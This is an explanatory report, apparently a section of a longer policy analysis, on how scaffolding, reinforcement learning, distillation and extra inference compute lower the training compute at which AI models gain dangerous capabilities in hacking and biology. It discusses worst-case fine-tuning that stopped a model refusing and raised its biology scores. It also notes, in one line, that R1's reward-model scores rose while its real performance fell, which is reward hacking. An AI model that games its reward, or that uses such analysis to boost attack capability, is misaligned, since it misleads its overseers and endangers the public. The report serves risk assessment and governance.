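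However, developers have worked intensively on making AI better at fixing bugs. In its 2024 study, METR suggested that more easy gains might remain on dangerous tasks, which developers have less reason to optimize for. Similar scores among good coding scaffolds therefore don't show that hacking or biology scaffolds are close to their limits.

### Whether the gains fade

Scaffolds often compensate for a model's weaknesses, which developers can train out of later models. In an example Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit on how much text it could handle. The company's coding scaffold therefore kept replacing the agent with a fresh one that started from written handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the company dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into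 small stages.

Benchmark scores show some of the same trend. In the SWE-bench results that Hu and colleagues collected, an elaborate scaffold called OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model's smaller room for improvement explains only part of this change, because OpenHands also multiplied its odds of success by less (1.3, compared with 1.8 for the older model). Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and each time Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard bugs. AISI also saw the gap between minimal and elaborate scaffolds start to close, but couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the latest models.

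The opposing view is that better models make new kinds of scaffold worthwhile. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the prediction failed when five models were tested in three scaffolds on research and file-reading tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were only 3 points apart on the easier tasks but 28 points apart on the harder ones. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures makes the gaps 13 and 14 points. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and the simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools, so the 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's loop alone.

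Hu and colleagues found that better models can gain either less or more from a scaffold. On bug fixing, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points to 2.7 as the Qwen models improved. On writing whole programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Among DeepSeek's models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode on bug fixing, the mid-range models gained more, and the strongest gained almost nothing, scoring 34.3% and 33.7% with the two scaffolds.

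Scaffolds seem to help most with tasks a model can almost do, since a weaker model can't use an elaborate scaffold and a stronger one doesn't need it. Anthropic found the same pattern when it added an agent that tested finished apps by clicking through them like a user. With Opus 4.6, the agent became unnecessary for many jobs but still helped with those at the edge of the model's ability. If this is right, scaffold gains fade on any fixed test as models improve but persist on harder work. Danger-onset compute is by definition the level at which models can only just do the dangerous task, so the scaffold gain there could be much larger than the average gain on a familiar benchmark.

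Experiments by Kim and colleagues give some evidence against large gains at that edge, though. Better scaffolds let an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one on the first attempt, averaged over all questions. If both models trained on the same amount of text, that is a compute-equivalent gain of at least 4. But on the hard questions, given 128 attempts, the small model solved 71% with the old scaffold and 71% to 73% with the new ones, against 78% for the larger model. The new scaffolds mostly made the small model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer. That would help an attacker who has only one chance much more than one who can keep trying.

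### What this means for a fixed danger estimate

If developers are training scaffold skills into their models, a new model in a simple scaffold already shows most of what it can do, so an estimate of danger-onset compute based on that model needs little further reduction. But danger-onset compute doesn't rise again when the scaffold becomes unnecessary, because the skill now comes from post-training, not from more pretraining compute. Older models whose weights are already public also keep any gains from scaffolds.

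If new models keep making new scaffolds useful, an estimate of the threshold based on today's scaffolds will become too high. A new scaffold could give released models a dangerous capability without further training. But a scaffold can't lower the threshold below the training compute a model needs to benefit from it. For example, if a capability normally appears at 10^26 FLOP and an elaborate scaffold helps only models trained with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that scaffold can't bring the threshold below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, however much it helps larger models.

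Most recent comparisons report percentage points rather than the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated, so it's easier to say that scaffolding lowers the threshold than to say by how much.

### Why a weak scaffold gives too high a threshold

Imagine that testers call a model dangerous if it completes half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. They test three models in a weak scaffold:

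| Training compute (FLOP) | Weak scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 20% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 75% |

The testers see only the middle column, so they estimate that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. An attacker with the good scaffold needs a model trained with only 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore looks about three times lower than necessary but is three times too high.

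Capability tests can underestimate a model, but apart from luck and faulty scoring, they don't overestimate what it can do under the test conditions. A model may fail only because the testers didn't find a good way to use it. This is called under-elicitation, and its effect can be large. Starace cites a forecast of agent capabilities in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench with little elicitation and 62% with more.

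AISI, an official tester, acknowledges that it may also underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities, since it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much inference compute as possible and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. An attacker with stolen weights may have fewer restrictions and much more time.

METR (2024) advises testers to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of later enhancement. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising. Neither method can rule out a better scaffold that nobody has built yet, so METR also suggests a safety margin, which has to allow for further training as well. In 2026, AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

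## Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Unlike scaffolding, further training changes a model's weights. It has produced some of the largest capability gains of the past few years at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, including people who could not afford to pretrain a comparable model.

### Learning from examples

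Fine-tuning on examples works much like pretraining, but with far less text. Each example pairs a request with a good response. The model predicts the response one token at a time, and training adjusts the weights to make the right tokens more likely. After enough examples, the model answers new requests in a similar way.

The formula C = 6ND still gives the compute for fine-tuning, but D, the number of training tokens, is much smaller than in pretraining. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. The model's pretraining had used 14.8 trillion. Even three passes through the examples would therefore use less than a thousandth of the compute used in pretraining.

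The examples also limit what the model learns. People who write solutions usually leave out the wrong turns and the checking, so a model that imitates these solutions doesn't learn to check its work. Guo and colleagues suspected that such examples could keep a model from finding better ways to reason, so they trained one version without any.

### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, only questions and a way to score the answers. For math, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek's training repeated four steps:

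1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. Each token involves some chance, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example ignores.)
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Limits on the size of each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

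The comparison in step 3 gives answer i an "advantage" of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

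Guo and colleagues applied this method directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high school math students. Its answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, even though the researchers had given it no examples of checking its work.

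R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. Most of the 805,000 examples used in the later fine-tuning were correct answers sampled from an earlier stage of R1. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot, which was built on the same pretraining.

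| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

The gains are largest in math and programming, where a program can check answers quickly. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on real software bugs because each attempt takes a long time to test. They also had trouble with tasks that have no right answer, such as writing, where a second model has to score the responses. When R1 was trained on these scores for too long, the scores rose but its real performance got worse, so the researchers used them only in the last 400 steps.

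The table probably understates the effect of reasoning training because, as Epoch AI points out, DeepSeek-V3 had already been trained on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

DeepSeek used 147,000 chip hours on Nvidia H800s to train R1-Zero and R1 and create the fine-tuning data. At $2 an hour, this cost $294,000, excluding pretraining and earlier experiments on smaller models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero alone at 3.75% of pretraining compute, measured in chip hours.

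The share was probably even smaller in FLOP, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which leaves chips partly idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, so reinforcement learning added 0.5% to 2% to the pretraining compute.

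### How much pretraining this replaces

Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10 is based mainly on OpenAI's models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of the GPT series. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match the score of a reasoning model such as o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

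Epoch AI found similar results for Anthropic's Claude models, but it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. It considers this plausible because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet, when used without its longer reasoning, as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

Part of the gain comes from the longer reasoning that such training makes useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which makes its output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of roughly 3. An estimate that assumes limited inference compute should then use 3 rather than 10 when calculating the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous.

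The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others gained more than 5 percentage points. Creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken barely improved. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so they may make reasoning training look more broadly useful than it is.

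The estimate may be too low because Epoch AI's curve attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, although those models also had better pretraining methods. The curve therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much is needed to match o1. A CEG of 10 lowers danger-onset compute by one order of magnitude, but with a range of 1 to 100, the reduction could be anywhere from zero to two orders of magnitude.

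### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip hours studying how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-curve:

R(C) − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 the starting success rate and A the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model gets 1% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement takes place within a hundredfold increase in compute.

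The curve also closely predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half.

So more reinforcement learning can make up for only a limited amount of missing pretraining. If a dangerous task requires a success rate above the model's ceiling, extra compute with the same method and problems won't achieve it. Bigger models have higher ceilings. A model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, out of a much larger total, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model after one-sixth as much reinforcement learning.

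But the ceiling depends on the reinforcement learning recipe as well as the pretrained model. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one version of the training, with no change to the pretraining. Longer answers also raised it. An estimate of the lowest training compute at which reinforcement learning can produce a dangerous model may therefore become too high when somebody finds a better recipe.

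DeepSeek's results with small models support this. In its early reinforcement learning experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The method started to work well at 32 billion parameters. But DeepSeek later got it to work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training. The minimum size for reinforcement learning to work evidently depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

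### Cheap at first, then expensive

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns from reinforcement learning with those from longer reasoning. In OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord roughly calculates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

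Labs accepted such poor returns because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning added 1% to o1's pretraining compute, ten times as much for o3 would add 10%, raising total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's launch chart suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that labs would soon be unable to scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute.

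Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. The data are indeed limited. OpenAI's original o1 charts, for example, have no numbers on the compute axis. Models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, and Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms. A curve for one training method doesn't account for those algorithmic improvements.

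Ord's argument still matters for a cap on total training compute. A lab that already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning can't scale it up much further without hitting the cap. But someone starting with a pretrained model that has had little reinforcement learning can still get the first gains with a few percent of the pretraining compute.

### The share of training compute

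AI developers mostly keep secret how much of their training compute goes into reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone, and says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o's pretraining.

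*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, gives the clearest figure from 2026. It reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed that more compute went into reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining its base model. Composer is a specialized product, so its share may be unusually high. Reinforcement learning took about half of training compute or more for both Composer 1.5 and Grok 4, compared with perhaps 1% for o1 in 2024.

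At such shares, whether a cap counts only pretraining compute or all training compute matters a lot. Suppose a dangerous capability normally appears at 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and reinforcement learning with a CEG of 10 brings this down to 10^25. If the reinforcement learning itself takes another 10^25 FLOP, the model needs 2 × 10^25 in total. The threshold then falls by a factor of 10 for a cap on pretraining, but only by a factor of 5 for a cap on all training.

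### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or just makes it use old ones more reliably. One way to find out is to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds with probability p on one attempt, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. An ordinary test with a single attempt would almost always miss this ability.

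*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and picture-based math problems. The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems without reinforcement learning than with it, given 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

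Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found a similar result in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It examined 29 grade-school math problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. However, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when a training run that had seemed to level off continued for another 2,000 steps. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings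 out existing abilities, while longer training can add modest new ones.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested models with too little reinforcement learning. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found strategies beyond those of the original model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that the clearest gains came on puzzles made of grids of letters, where the original model did poorly. It also reports its own test on artificial problems that call for new strategies, in which reinforcement learning in stages raised the tested model's success rate to 100% on one family of problems.

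The training method may explain both results. A model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If its chance of success is 1 in 100, a group of 16 answers contains at least one right answer about 15% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, this falls to 0.16%, and the model learns almost nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes a curriculum in which training on easier problems could raise the chance of success on harder ones until the model can learn from those too.

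On the current evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning on math mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but longer or better-organized training can go beyond that. How far is unclear, because letter puzzles and artificial problems are very different from hacking or biology, and commercial labs use much more compute than any of these experiments. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger scale, or practice on tasks with many steps, would change their result.

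### Why greater reliability also lowers the threshold

New abilities clearly lower danger-onset compute. Greater reliability can too, because an attacker has a limited inference budget. At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 50%, one attempt gives the same chance. A smaller model can then do the dangerous task within the stated budget, even if the training taught it nothing new.

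The effect is much larger on long tasks. If an attack has 20 steps that must each work the first time, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing the attack from about one in a million to 36%. Training that only made each step more reliable has, in practice, given the model the ability to carry out the whole attack.

Reliability matters less when an attacker can check and repeat each step. A model with a 50% success rate on each step would then need about two tries per step, or 40 in total, to complete a 20-step attack. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers the training compute threshold most for attacks where mistakes are hard to notice or have serious consequences.

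If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a pretrained model already has, testers can get early warning of danger by giving that model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task and checking whether any succeed. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, this test can miss dangers that appear only after more training.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation can give a small model abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, on R1's roughly 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The table shows three of these models, along with a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

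| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion, distilled | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

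The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on contest math but much lower on science and programming. At 32 billion parameters, distillation clearly outperformed reinforcement learning on every test and used far less compute. Distillation seems to add abilities as well as reliability. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested, including large ones.

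Much of the compute behind these abilities doesn't appear in the students' totals. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, assuming it trained on about as much text as Llama 3.1-405B, which has about fifty times as many parameters. Fine-tuning on R1's examples added at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of a percent. Pretraining R1, the teacher, had used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the student's total. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked the teacher but allowed a student that outscores GPT-4o on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

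The teacher also has to generate the fine-tuning data only once. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip hours, worth about $10,000, to produce the data, and it used the same examples for all six students. Anyone with access to R1 could produce more such data.

Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic text in the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those answers, in which case some of its ability came from OpenAI's compute. As AI-written text makes up more of the web, a new model's training compute will be a less accurate measure of the total compute that produced its abilities.

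A distilled model is normally less capable than its teacher, so distillation is unlikely to produce the first model with a dangerous capability. Once such a model exists and others can obtain its outputs, the training compute they need to reach the same capability may drop by an order of magnitude or more. A cap on training compute that prevents the first dangerous model would also prevent this drop. A cap adopted after that model's release would have to be much lower to stop others from training dangerous models.

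### Fine-tuning an open model for biology and hacking

The most direct evidence on dangerous abilities comes from tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an expert attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch.

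In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing to answer and could browse the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the DeepSeek model in the same way, so it may be capable of higher scores.

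Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking ability. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points each. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle.

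They attribute this to the extensive reinforcement learning gpt-oss had already been through before the experiment. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix that. METR had similarly concluded about GPT-4 that a competently trained model is hard to improve much further. If this is right, estimates of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous need only a small reduction for this kind of extra fine-tuning when they are based on a fully post-trained model, but a much larger one when they are based on pretrained models.

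The study probably doesn't show the worst that an attacker could do. Its training data were limited, its scaffolds were simple, and OpenAI was judging its own release. It also didn't try adding back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, although gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained on twice as much of that text. The hacking scores are out of date, since AISI has seen a newer model complete a simulated network attack.

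## Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A trained model can do more when it is given more inference compute. A cap on training compute doesn't count this, and one person with one task needs little of it compared with what training took. Even a thousand times the inference in the earlier 100-million-token example would use only 1/450 of the model's training compute. How much this weakens a cap depends on how much training compute the extra inference can replace, and on which tasks.

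### Four ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer. A model that has learned to reason writes out its working before it answers. Each extra token adds another 2N operations, where N is the model's parameter count, and gives the model more working to build on. It can check a result, find a mistake and try a different approach.

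Another way is to run the model many times on the same task, starting afresh each time, because one attempt may work where the others failed.

A checker can also guide the search before a solution is complete. The model writes several possible next steps, a program or a second model scores them, and the model continues only from the best. This can save a lot of compute. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack, checking every step reduced the work from about a million complete attempts to about 40 tries at single steps.

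Finally, many agents can work at once on different parts of the task or on different approaches, and share what they find. If the work divides well, 1,000 agents can do in an hour what would take one agent six weeks.

### The chance of at least one success

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula given earlier. At p = 1%, 250 attempts give a chance of about 92%. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on p times k, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

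In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each bug in a smaller version of SWE-bench. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, built on stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

That is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula gives when applied to the average success rate. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. In reality, its chance was high on some bugs and close to zero on others. An attacker who knows only a model's average success rate can overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts in the same way. Suppose that rate is 1% because the model has a 2% chance on half of all targets and no chance on the rest. After 250 attempts, the chance of getting into a randomly chosen target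 is about 50%, not the 92% calculated from the average, and further attempts add almost nothing.

Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results reaches 80% only after about 24,000 attempts.

A model can also get stuck on one wrong idea. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI let models submit many answers in a single long run, without telling them which were right. On four of the five main tests, at least 92% of these runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, with much of the token budget unused.

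Models can solve more problems when their inference compute is split into several fresh runs instead of one long run, but newer models benefit less. When AISI split a fixed budget into ten separate runs, the average share solved on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it rose by only 3 percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run, so the formula for repeated attempts accounts for less of what they gain from inference compute.

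### Recognizing a success

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Brown and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer competition math problems. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when answers were chosen automatically, by voting or by scoring with a second model, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a rare correct answer, because most attempts disagree with it.

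The checker has to be more accurate the rarer the successes are. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 1% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.01% of the model's answers are right, that share falls to about 1%. More attempts also give the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first built a checker from a public set of human ratings, and found that picking the highest-scoring of many answers was enough to exploit its flaws.

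A model that can keep trying does better when it is told only whether each answer is right or wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when AISI gave the models this feedback, but only 9 when it didn't.

Because an exploit is much easier to check than a biology protocol, repeated attempts should lower danger-onset compute more for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

### The exchange rate

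The exchange rate, r, is the factor by which inference compute must grow to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If r is 30, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 30 times as much inference to do equally well, and one trained with a hundredth needs 900 times as much. Turned around, multiplying inference compute by M replaces a factor of

M^(1 / log₁₀ r)

in training compute. This is the compute-equivalent gain of the extra inference.

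| Increase in inference compute | Training replaced if r = 15 | If r = 30 | If r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 50 times | 23 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 360 times | 110 times | 32 times |

The table assumes a constant exchange rate, which holds only over a limited range. The increase in inference compute must also be measured from the budget used in the existing danger estimate. If testers already gave the model 50 million tokens, only the tokens an attacker can add beyond that count.

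*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports an early, clean measurement of r. Jones trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex by playing against themselves. On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the size of the search before each move from 1 position to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, networks could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, so r was about 15. At that rate, going from the smallest search to the largest improved play as much as increasing training compute about 200-fold. But the largest training runs used only about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of what GPT-4 took, and a computer can simulate Hex perfectly, unlike most dangerous tasks.

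Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, gathered evidence from other studies on five techniques for making this trade. With AlphaCode, a system that writes many programs and tests them, about 32 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same rule. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

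They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. For these tasks, they thought a millionfold increase in inference compute could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. This rate is poor (r = 100), but it holds over a much longer range. They gave hacking as a possible example.

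Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarizes these two studies as finding that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, which puts r between 10 and 100.

### Small language models against large ones

Snell and colleagues compared extra inference compute with extra training compute on 500 competition math problems. They gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute, which it used either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search for solutions with a checker that scored each step. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, was trained on the same amount of text, and answered each problem once.

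For a fair comparison, both models had to use the same total compute. If the small model takes X FLOP to train and Y FLOP to run normally, the large one takes 14X and 14Y. The small model can then multiply its inference by m, where

X + mY = 14X + 14Y, so m = 14 + 13X/Y

A model that processes few tokens in its lifetime has a large X/Y, which leaves a lot of compute to spend on each token. For example, m is about 258 if the model generates 0.16 tokens for every token of pretraining, but about 16 if it generates 22.

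With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems. The large model did better on the hardest problems, where extra inference compute barely helped the small one, and it often did better under heavy use too. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the small model to revise and check answers, and they didn't count the compute for the 2,048 samples they used to estimate each problem's difficulty.

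Matching total compute is too strict on the small model when assessing a cap on training. The cap limits training compute but not inference compute, so an attacker can go past 258 times the usual inference if it is worth the money. The result on the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved, matters more because a dangerous task near the limit of a model's ability is likely to be hard in the same sense.

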